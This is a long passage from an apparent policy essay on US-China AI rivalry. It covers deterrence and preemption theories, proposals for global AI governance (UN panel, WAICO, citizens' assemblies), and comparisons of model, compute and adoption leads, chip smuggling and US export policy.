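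Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that nuclear deterrence worked in the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to do so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more sympathetic to MAIM, because mutual deterrence would slow AI development in both countries, while a race speeds it up. But they think MAIM would become very unstable if developers learn to keep out spies and hackers, because the only remaining threat would be a missile strike.

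Threats of retaliation may also fail to deter the losing side. The coalition could threaten to destroy China's AI projects if China attacks the coalition's, but China might welcome the exchange. Mueller compares it to a chess player giving up a rook to take a queen.

### Could an AI leader defeat a nuclear power?

A rival has much less reason to attack if the leader could never defeat it. Fearon argues in a 2025 chapter that the leader could never defeat a state with well-protected nuclear weapons. His is the best-known theory of why a weakening state might attack, and he thinks AI would not weaken a nuclear state in the way that matters for that theory.

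Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before 1945, a state that weak could not have survived against a determined great power without a strong ally. Nuclear weapons have made North Korea reasonably safe from invasion. America's far larger arsenal has neither changed that nor led the Kim family to give up its weapons. Even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country conquer such a state.

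Even if AI made perfect missile defence possible, a threatened state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs, or hide them on the seabed. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which the side that cares more can outbid the other by accepting a higher risk of catastrophe. He concludes that the prospect of China getting AGI first justifies neither an arms race nor a preemptive strike. He worries more about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and thinks the United States and China might cooperate against them.

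A supporter of the strategy cannot easily claim both that the lead will be overwhelming and that nobody will fight to prevent it. If Fearon is right, China has little to fear from an American lead and little reason to attack, but the coalition's stick would be of limited use against China, Russia or North Korea. If Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence could find the submarines and sabotage the missiles, the stick would work, but China would have a strong reason to strike before the coalition had that ability.

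War also depends on what leaders believe, and they may be wrong. A Chinese government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack even if the Americans could not disable it. Mueller recommends that the leading country avoid overselling what AGI could do in war. Amodei did the opposite with his comparison to medieval swordsmen. Mueller admits that governments have little control over such claims, because companies make them to attract investment.

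### What security scholars recommend instead of dominance

Several of these researchers want to make an attack pointless. Mueller suggests concealing and hardening AI facilities, spreading them among allies and avoiding any single site whose loss would cripple the industry. He also wants better ways to trace secret attacks, since a state that expects to stay anonymous has no reason to fear retaliation. These measures cost money and can slow AI development, so companies may resist them.

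Frelinger and Mueller built their "AGI Rideout" strategy around this approach, drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In nuclear strategy, a force rides out an attack if it survives and can still respond. A United States that could ride out China's AI advances would have less reason to panic at news of a Chinese breakthrough. Frelinger and Mueller also want American leaders to keep as many options open as possible, because nobody knows how AI will develop.

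Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence on foreign AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare all of society to withstand AI-related disasters. Mazarr admits that the promises alone would not be enough. The commitment problem applies to them too, so he relies mainly on resilience.

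This conflicts with MAIM at a basic level. Hendrycks and colleagues want the superpowers to agree not to fortify their data centres, so that each can be sure of stopping the other. Mazarr wants to protect American AI so well that nobody would try to stop it. Mueller points out that a country can't get the most out of both protection, which deters a rival, and vulnerability, which reassures it. For the coalition, protection looks like the safer choice only if its AI doesn't threaten China's survival, because a well-defended project to disarm China would be more alarming than an exposed one.

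Other contributors to the RAND and Perry World House collection put more emphasis on transparency between rivals. Kreps argues that the long, uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous, so a faster race could be safer if governments could follow each other's progress. She suggests tracking compute, auditing hardware and measuring data centres' electricity use. She hopes that AGI will help leaders predict how rivals would react in a crisis. Her argument depends on a degree of openness that racing companies and governments would have a strong reason to avoid.

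Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, takes nearly the opposite view of speed in the same volume. Nuclear deterrence took decades of diplomacy to become somewhat stable, while the balance in AI could change within weeks. He fears both a preemptive war and a "flash war", in which automated weapons react to each other faster than people can intervene. He recommends common standards for safety and security, ways to verify them, and rewards for countries that comply. In extreme cases, a group of states could threaten force. Brundage distinguishes this from preemption because the target would have broken a clearly defined rule. Such a rule would also give MAIM the threshold it lacks.

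Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would put recognisable hardware, markings or safety features in military AI, so that rivals could tell it apart from civilian AI. The proposal is meant to ease the security dilemma, but it would do less about the commitment problem, because a rival that could see the coalition's AI weapons clearly might fear them even more.

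RAND has continued to publish alternatives to a sprint for dominance. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, set out six archetypal strategies and several "no-regret steps" that could be the foundation of a full strategy. They expect national power to come from using AI across thousands of tasks in business, government and the armed forces, perhaps more slowly than enthusiasts think. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, proposes judging a country by its gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country could then come out ahead by managing risks better than its rivals. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, regard a stable balance between competitors as necessary for getting any of AI's benefits.

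*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to explain why such a balance is hard to reach. The basic model is a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated but end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons," the possibility of a preemptive strike, or repeated play makes the rivalry worse.

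Repeated play lets rivals punish each other for cheating, but Fearon's 1995 article describes a case where this fails. Two gunslingers both prefer peace to a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can count on punishing a betrayal, because it would kill him.

Root is more hopeful when the analysis includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse and AI that escapes control. These dangers could give the two governments reason to cooperate on stopping the spread of dangerous AI. The coalition could pursue this cooperation without giving up its lead, although it would have to work with the government it was trying to outclass.

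### Four years of chip controls without an attack

Supporters of the strategy can point out that China has not attacked anyone over AI in the four years since the American chip controls began. Chinese companies have looked for ways round the controls instead.

Mazarr offers one explanation. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and don't expect a moment of profound defeat. They also think that spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Mueller adds that Beijing might be content to let the Americans get to AGI first, then steal what it could and put the technology to better use. In that case, bombing the laboratories would be counterproductive. Chinese leaders may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

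This is good evidence that chip controls do not by themselves provoke a war. It is much weaker evidence about whether a decisive lead would provoke one, because China has never faced such a lead. The American lead is still only months, and in the illustration a small expected loss of power doesn't cause an attack either. A better test would come if the lead grew as large as it does in Anthropic's good scenario for 2028.

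Chip controls may also give China less to lose from one kind of attack. Mueller's list of possible targets includes chip factories, and TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips in Taiwan. If China could buy those chips freely, it would lose a great deal in a war that destroyed the factories. Cutting off its access reduces that loss, and destroying the factories might set American AI back by years. This is unlikely to start a war over Taiwan on its own, but it removes one reason for restraint.

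The strongest reply is that weakness can also invite aggression. If China led in AI, it might be more willing to invade Taiwan, and the United States would then have to decide whether to fight before it fell further behind. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the region at the start of an invasion, even though it would not help China conquer the United States. Mazarr also wants the United States to remain competitive, as do Hendrycks and colleagues, and none of these writers proposes preventing a war by letting China win the race.

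Their advice leaves room for a coalition with more limited aims, such as staying strong enough to defend Taiwan without trying to neutralise China's nuclear weapons. That would be a much smaller stick than the one Amodei described, and China might still not believe the coalition would stop there.

The slowdown Amodei called for in September 2026 could help by spreading any shift in power over more years, which would give China less reason to act suddenly. But if the coalition tightened chip controls to protect its lead during the slowdown, Chinese leaders might see only that they were falling further behind.

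## The objection that a group of democracies cannot govern a worldwide risk

Even a coalition that avoided war with China would make rules only for its own members. Jordan Ryan (2026) criticises the plan Amodei published in June on this ground in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, an essay for the Toda Peace Institute, a peace research organisation. Ryan praises Amodei for wanting governments to have the power to block dangerous models, and objects only to the plan's international part.

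### Ryan's argument

Someone who engineered a disease with an AI model's help would endanger people everywhere, whether or not their governments supported the coalition. An AI that escaped control in one country could do damage in any other. Ryan concludes that rules for such risks will work only if they apply worldwide.

Checking that countries keep the rules also requires inspecting the places where the danger is, but coalition members can mostly inspect only each other. Governments are more willing to follow rules they helped write, and countries outside the coalition would have had no part in writing them.

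Amodei often compares AI to nuclear weapons, but Ryan thinks Amodei forgets how states dealt with those weapons. States formed alliances, but also created a non-proliferation treaty and an inspection agency that included their rivals.

Developing countries appear once in Amodei's essay, as places that might receive AI's benefits. Ryan thinks many of them are among the most vulnerable to AI's dangers, because their hospitals have little spare capacity, their cyberdefences are weak and their economies rely on a few digital platforms. Leaving them out would also weaken the democracies' claim to write the rules, which depends on letting others take part.

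Ryan proposes four steps:

1. The United Nations (UN) General Assembly starts a process on verifying frontier AI before the next major leap in capability.
2. The states most vulnerable to biological and cyber risks take a central part in setting standards for testing and reporting.
3. Experts draw on decades of arms control to design checks that work between rivals who don't trust each other.
4. A body with wider legitimacy than any single coalition gets the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and, where necessary, restrict them. The UN would work alongside regional organisations and independent assessors.

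Ryan calls the coalition a closed group, which is a little unfair, since Amodei would admit any country that met the standards. But countries that joined later would still be accepting rules that others wrote, so the complaint about legitimacy is still valid.

The argument about verification is weaker, because there are few places to inspect. A UN panel found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15% (cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Brookings Institution, 2026). A coalition that included the United States could therefore inspect most of this computing power, if Washington let its partners in. It could not inspect China's data centres, but neither could a UN body without Beijing's consent.

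### The failed talks on biological weapons inspections

Ryan admits that verification has always been difficult in biology and computing. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a class of weapons but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. Governments later spent a decade negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001 and withdrew from the talks. American officials said that inspections would miss cheats while exposing biodefence work and company secrets. The other countries did not go ahead without the United States.

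Ryan reasonably sees this as a reason to start designing inspections early. But universal bodies have a weakness, because a decade of talks would be far too slow for AI, and even a finished text can fail if one powerful country refuses it.

The coalition would have this weakness too. The United States walked out in 2001 over an objection that a smaller membership would not have removed. It would also lead Amodei's group, and American AI companies guard their secrets at least as closely as drug companies do.

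The talks also did not show that inspections cannot work worldwide. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has inspectors, and almost every country is a member. It is easier to police than a ban on biological weapons because making chemical weapons in quantity takes a sizeable plant, whereas a small laboratory can grow a dangerous germ. Training a frontier model is more like the chemical case, since it takes a huge data centre, but using a stolen or open-weight model is more like the biological one, so inspectors might find every large data centre and still miss a terrorist with a copied model.

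### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in 2025, and neither can make binding rules. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, summarises research for governments. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members to three-year terms by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

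The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report less than five months later. Its central warning, quoted from the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, is that "current safeguards cannot keep pace" with AI's growing capabilities. The co-chairs, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

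A universal body can evidently move quickly when it only has to give advice. The UN's AI panel has moved faster than its climate panel, which takes six or seven years over each assessment, partly because governments left some arguments unsettled. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for 134 developing countries, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and adopted a vague resolution instead. Developing countries wanted more say in nominating the experts, while richer ones opposed any channel for government influence. Four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies.

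The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a meeting open to all 193 UN members. Delegations from 163 countries came to the first, held in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Several experts at a Brookings discussion thought it had gone fairly well, and more than one saw it as the first real chance for developing countries to shape global AI governance. Others found the talks abstract.

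In the consultations before Geneva, governments' top priority was capacity-building, meaning help with the skills and infrastructure to develop and govern AI, while most other groups prioritized safety. This complicates Ryan's second step, because governments with a central role in setting safety standards might care more about getting AI than about testing it. Still, a country with no AI experts can't contribute much to a testing standard, so some of the help may have to come before the standard is written.

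The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the next dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. They have to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The co-chairs of the first dialogue reported that countries still differed even on the scope of AI governance. The dialogue has no mandate to meet again after New York, and it is far from being an agency that could certify or restrict a model.

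### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has started its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan among them. By November it had 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). China became the first to ratify the agreement that month, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) also reported, but WAICO was not yet fully operational.

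WAICO's stated aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Its Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The law professor Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) suggests that WAICO could issue binding principles without negotiating another treaty, and that the UN would then find them hard to ignore.

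Experts at the Brookings discussion said WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments, and that it had no Western and few African participants. The remark about Africa is puzzling, because Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, counts ten African countries among the original 29. But the broader criticism is fair so far. Some of the experts thought China had helped other countries more by releasing open-weight models than through diplomacy.

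WAICO has no Western members, so it is not the universal body Ryan wants. It is also unlikely to adopt the ban on AI-powered repression that Amodei wants, because its founders include Belarus and Cuba. But it can offer developing countries a founding seat, which Amodei's plan does not promise them. These countries may not have to choose a side, since Kazakhstan has joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths.

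The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* takes the objection further than Ryan does. It argues that a global safety framework could not work without China's government and companies, and blames American chip controls for preventing one. It also cites Amodei's 2017 warning that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". But four years of controls have not kept China out of the UN process, and it was Washington that voted against the panel. Still, Beijing gives up little by taking part in talks, and it might be much less willing to admit inspectors from countries that refuse to sell it chips.

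### Middle powers and citizens' assemblies

Other proposals start with middle powers, countries that have some influence over AI but cannot match the United States or China. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends that they form small coalitions. Some coalitions would pool computing power and expertise to depend less on American and Chinese suppliers. Brazil's AI plan, for example, supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. Others would agree on technical standards for problems such as detecting deepfakes, so that developers would not have to pay for separate certification in each country. The think tank suggests Britain as an organiser because the country has strong safety research and talks to both Washington and Beijing.

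Chatham House acknowledges that the UN process cannot bind the United States or China. Pooling compute would not give middle powers much weight either, since all other countries combined have only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Their strength is in the supply chain. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could demand a real say in the coalition's rules in return for helping with chip controls. Kenya and Bolivia have nothing similar to bargain with.

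Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, wants to involve ordinary people as well as governments. The political theorist proposes a process in three stages:

1. Chatbots ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should not do, and draft a short statement within months.
2. People from around the world discuss and revise the draft with each other online.
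3. Local and national citizens' assemblies consider the main questions and send their results to a global assembly, ideally with the UN as convener.

The final text would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners have cited for decades even though no court can enforce it. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or preferential supplies of chips.

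Parts of this have already worked on a smaller scale. Meta ran online discussions with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries in 2022, and Anthropic's AI interviewer questioned almost 81,000 users in one week in 2025. In Fortune (2023), Landemore, Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang pointed to a pilot global assembly on climate in 2021. Patel and Wilson (2025) report in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that by 2025 organisers were setting up a lasting version, again starting with climate.

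The first stage is the least convincing. It would reach only people who use the chatbots, and the companies that own the models would control the summary. Landemore acknowledges both problems and cites an Economist investigation that found models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries surveyed. A global assembly would be fairer, but if organisers drew 1,000 members in proportion to population, about 170 would come from China, where people can't safely contradict their government in public.

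In September 2026, Landemore and Tang, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, connected public participation to the slowdown Amodei had just proposed. They too see the race as a trust dilemma, and they think escaping it requires verification and a witness everyone believes. Evaluators who are chosen by the AI companies and apply the companies' own thresholds could not reassure a rival government.

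According to *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, citizens can set norms on safety and responsibility, but diagnosing a technical failure takes specialists, and an emergency often calls for a quick response. An assembly could therefore help with the legitimacy Ryan wants by deciding what inspectors should check for, but someone else would have to carry out the inspections.

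### What a small group can do better

Defenders of the coalition can reply that a small group can start now. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking machines without waiting for the Wassenaar Arrangement's members to agree. Amodei argues that even if the rest of the world never joined, the coalition would leave democracies in the strongest position to contain repressive governments.

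Small groups can grow, too. In 1947, 23 countries signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, and its successor, the World Trade Organization, has 166 members. This precedent is encouraging for Amodei's strategy, but China did not join the WTO until 2001. Ryan Fedasiuk, in *A Peace Etched in Silicon*, also favours American-led coalitions of free societies, but warns that partners will turn against Washington if it treats them as "vassals rather than stakeholders".

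The strongest part of the defence is that a few like-minded countries can agree on stricter rules than the whole world could. Suppose four developers can build frontier models, three inside the coalition and one outside, and each independently has a 2% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. Weak rules would halve that chance, and strict ones would cut it to 0.2%. The yearly chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 3.9% if weak rules covered all four developers, but about 2.6% if strict rules covered only the three in the coalition. These numbers are invented, but they show how stricter rules can make up for missing members.

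| Rules | Chance of a catastrophe each year |
|---|---|
| None | 7.8% |
| Weak rules for all four developers | 3.9% |
| Strict rules for the coalition's three | 2.6% |
| Strict rules for all four | 0.8% |

Strict rules for three developers work better here than weak rules for all four. But most of the remaining 2.6% risk comes from the outsider, as Ryan would expect, and no coalition rule reduces it. If two of the four developers were outside, the coalition's strict rules would leave a 4.3% risk, slightly worse than weak rules for everyone. The coalition would also lose its advantage if the outsider took more risks to catch up.

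So far, democracies have not agreed on strict rules. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that asks developers for up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release, but participation is voluntary and the order rules out mandatory licensing. The European Union has postponed its obligations for high-risk AI by 16 months. Amodei's coalition would first have to persuade its own members to adopt the testing he wants.

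### Which tasks need every major power

Whether a coalition is large enough depends on the task. Some work helps even if only one country does it, but on other tasks a single country that refuses can undo everyone else's efforts.

| Task | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|
| Finding and fixing bugs in common software | Any country or company with a good enough model |
| Testing models before companies sell them at home | Each country by itself |
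| Denying advanced chips to a rival | The few countries that make the chips and machines |
| Screening orders for custom-made DNA | Every country with companies that sell it |
| Keeping dangerous open-weight models off the internet | Every country whose developers could make one |
| Slowing the growth of frontier capabilities | The United States and China at least |

A coalition could do the first three without China. Once someone has fixed a bug in a popular browser, people in China can install the update too. But DNA screening in some countries would not stop a terrorist from ordering DNA from a country that did not check. An American ban on dangerous open-weight models would likewise achieve little if a Chinese company published an equally capable model a few months later.

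None of these tasks needs all 193 UN members, and a slowdown could begin with two. But the other 191 would live with the consequences if it failed, so they have a strong claim to a say in how much risk the two take. China's participation is harder to replace, because a coalition without it could slow only its own companies.

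## How large the AI lead is and whether it becomes military superiority

With China outside, the coalition's influence over it would depend largely on being ahead in AI. A country can be ahead in the ability of its best models, its compute, how widely its businesses and government use AI, or the AI weapons its forces have in service. At the end of 2026 the United States leads by some months in models and by a wide margin in compute, while China leads on several measures of industrial strength. AI weapons in service matter most for the stick, but nobody has published a good comparison of them.

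### Models

In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. That fits the longest independent record, from Epoch AI, which combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. By that measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, ranging from four to 14. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.

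On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which made the gap look much smaller. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, rated K3 about level with Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, but behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

How far behind Kimi K3 was depended heavily on the task. The Decoder reported that it came first in a ranking of web design code, where people vote for the result they prefer, but did badly on very hard mathematics. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American governments, found that K3 was far behind in hacking.

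| Test (July–August 2026) | Kimi K3 | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Web design code, rated by human voters | 1,679 | 1,631 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Professional office tasks | 1,668 | 1,760 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Hardest level of the FrontierMath test | 39% | Close to 90% for the best |
| Flaws in Chrome turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average for the best |
| Steps completed in a simulated attack on a company network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 on average for the best |

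The simulated network had about 20 computers, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to break through it. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. The network had no defenders, so these models might not do as well against a real company. The testers turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attacking.

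So K3 was nearly level on everyday commercial work and far behind on some work an intelligence agency would care about. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that it was six months behind overall, with four months as the minimum. He thought Moonshot had trained it partly on other models' answers, and that it probably did better on tests than in practice.

By some widely quoted figures, American AI models are only slightly ahead of Chinese ones. Stanford University's AI Index found that the best American model led by 2.7% in March 2026 and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence, using a different ranking, put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put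 it at about 3%. But in late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned that Chinese models could slip up to nine months behind.

These percentages are a poor measure of how much more one model can do. Stanford's figure uses scores that work like chess ratings, which have an arbitrary zero point. At a rating of around 1,500, a 2.7% lead means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Both models can answer most people's questions well, so votes on their answers can't show that only one of them can break into a browser.

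Months are a better measure, but a lead of the same number of months means more when AI is improving faster. Suppose the length of task that the best models can finish doubles every four months. A model seven months behind can then finish tasks about a third as long. If the length doubled every two months instead, a model seven months behind could finish tasks only about an eleventh as long. This supports Anthropic's view that a lead of a few months will matter more later than it does now.

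### Compute

Anthropic puts Huawei's total computing output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures match a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that is deliberately generous to Huawei. It assumes that the company made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and will make two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Other estimates are similar or lower. In testimony from June 2026, Feith cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 1 to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

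Huawei's most powerful chip has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which is four years old. Epoch AI expects the company to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Huawei's main problem is high-bandwidth memory, which China can't yet make in large quantities.

China can also use chips it bought or smuggled in, so a year's output from Huawei understates China's supply. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production records to estimate that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. That ratio is about seven to one, compared with five to one in the UN panel's figures for the largest supercomputers. The elevenfold advantage in Anthropic's paper is a forecast of what America could have if it tightened its controls.

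This advantage has produced surprisingly little so far. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet a Zhipu model reached the top of a global ranking for coding agents in June 2026.

### Adoption and industry

No single number measures how well a country uses AI. China leads the world in industrial robot installations, AI patents and publications, according to the Stanford index (Rogelberg, 2026), but the United States has more of the patents that other inventors build on. Robots and patents are only rough signs of adoption, because many factory robots use little AI and many patents are never put to use.

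The American lead in AI looks large when measured by revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But Chinese companies charge much less and give many of their models away, so their share of use must be larger than their share of revenue.

China's clearest advantage is its capacity to use powerful AI once it has it. Chhabra, of Anthropic, told the Senate that China's manufacturing and defence industry is more than twice the size of America's and can build over 200 times as many ships. He also said China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as America. China's grid keeps 80 to 100% more capacity than it needs, compared with about 15% in American regions, so new data centres are much easier to connect in China.

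### How a lead leaks away

The seven-month average has been fairly stable because Chinese companies have several ways of following the leader cheaply. The simplest is smuggling chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, though the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some may have come through Malaysia, because China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

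Chinese companies can also rent American chips abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models in South-East Asian data centres, which is legal because American export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents from cloud providers. The upper bound is almost certainly far too high, but even the lower one would add about a third to China's domestic compute, so the real American advantage may be well below seven to one.

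Distillation needs far fewer chips. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese companies in September 2026 of training on American models, though analysts pointed to greater efficiency as another explanation. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) defends distillation as a widely accepted technique in the industry. The industry does accept companies distilling their own models, but not secretly copying a competitor's.

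Distillation probably doesn't explain most of China's progress. Brookings calls it a partial factor and describes how Moonshot trained a model using less precise numbers, which makes the model faster and cheaper to run. Distillation may also leave gaps. The Decoder suggests that it may partly explain K3's poor results in the hacking tests. American companies train their public models to refuse to write serious exploits, so a Chinese company would find few examples to copy.

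Theft would close the gap fastest, because a stolen model works as well as the original for anyone with enough chips to run it. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) mention at least one known breach of a major AI company and think security at these companies is often too weak to stop a capable state.

The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that knowledge spreads even when nobody steals it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and kept its methods secret. But competitors learned from its success that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that racing ahead often speeds up competitors instead of leaving them behind. The example shows that leads in ideas are short, but not that the leader gains nothing, since DeepSeek was still following OpenAI.

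Some leads last. The West has kept its lead in extreme ultraviolet lithography and stealth aircraft for decades because these depend on factories, money and craft knowledge that can't be downloaded. This is the best argument for building a strategy around chips, and a reason not to expect a lead in models to last without a lead in chips.

A coalition would have an even smaller lead over everyone else. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone with enough compute can run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The British testing institute estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten in early 2025. Stopping one Chinese company from publishing its models would not help much, because China has dozens of strong laboratories (Gul, 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*).

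### American chip policy since 2025

The American government has both restricted and encouraged chip sales to China since 2025. It allowed Nvidia to sell the H20, a weakened chip designed for the Chinese market, but Chinese regulators then banned companies from buying it, apparently to help domestic suppliers. President Trump also suggested selling a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30 to 50%. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated that such a chip would still have 12 to 17 times the computing power of the H20.

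In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an older chip than Blackwell but far better than anything made in China, in return for 25% of the revenue. Rules issued in January 2026 required the chips to be tested in an American laboratory and barred a company from sending China more than half as many as it sold in the United States, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

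Congress began to push back the same month. The AI OVERWATCH bill, sponsored by Republican Brian Mast, would make the administration notify Congress before exporting AI chips to China and other adversaries, and would let Congress block the sale. The version a House committee approved would also ban Blackwell sales to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). This bill and MATCH, the other bill Amodei supports, were still pending in June.

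In November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the AI chip licence records, as announced in its *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that companies had asked to send China 3.4 million chips and that the Commerce Department had approved 879,868. Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, although the Pentagon lists both as Chinese military companies.

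The records mark these chips as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July the official in charge of export controls told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, and estimates of China's total compute run from about 2 million H100-equivalents to the 2.8 million in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* If all the approved chips arrived and were about as powerful as an H200, they would increase China's compute by 30 to 45%, and the full 3.4 million would more than double it.

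### Should America sell chips to China?

Supporters of the sales argue that they bring money to American companies and, through the 25% share, to the government. They also argue that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips and software, and deny Huawei the customers it needs to improve. The administration adds that the chips are generations old. Supporters also say the United States can use sales to win concessions from China. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume Nvidia sales to get China to restart its exports of rare earths and magnets.

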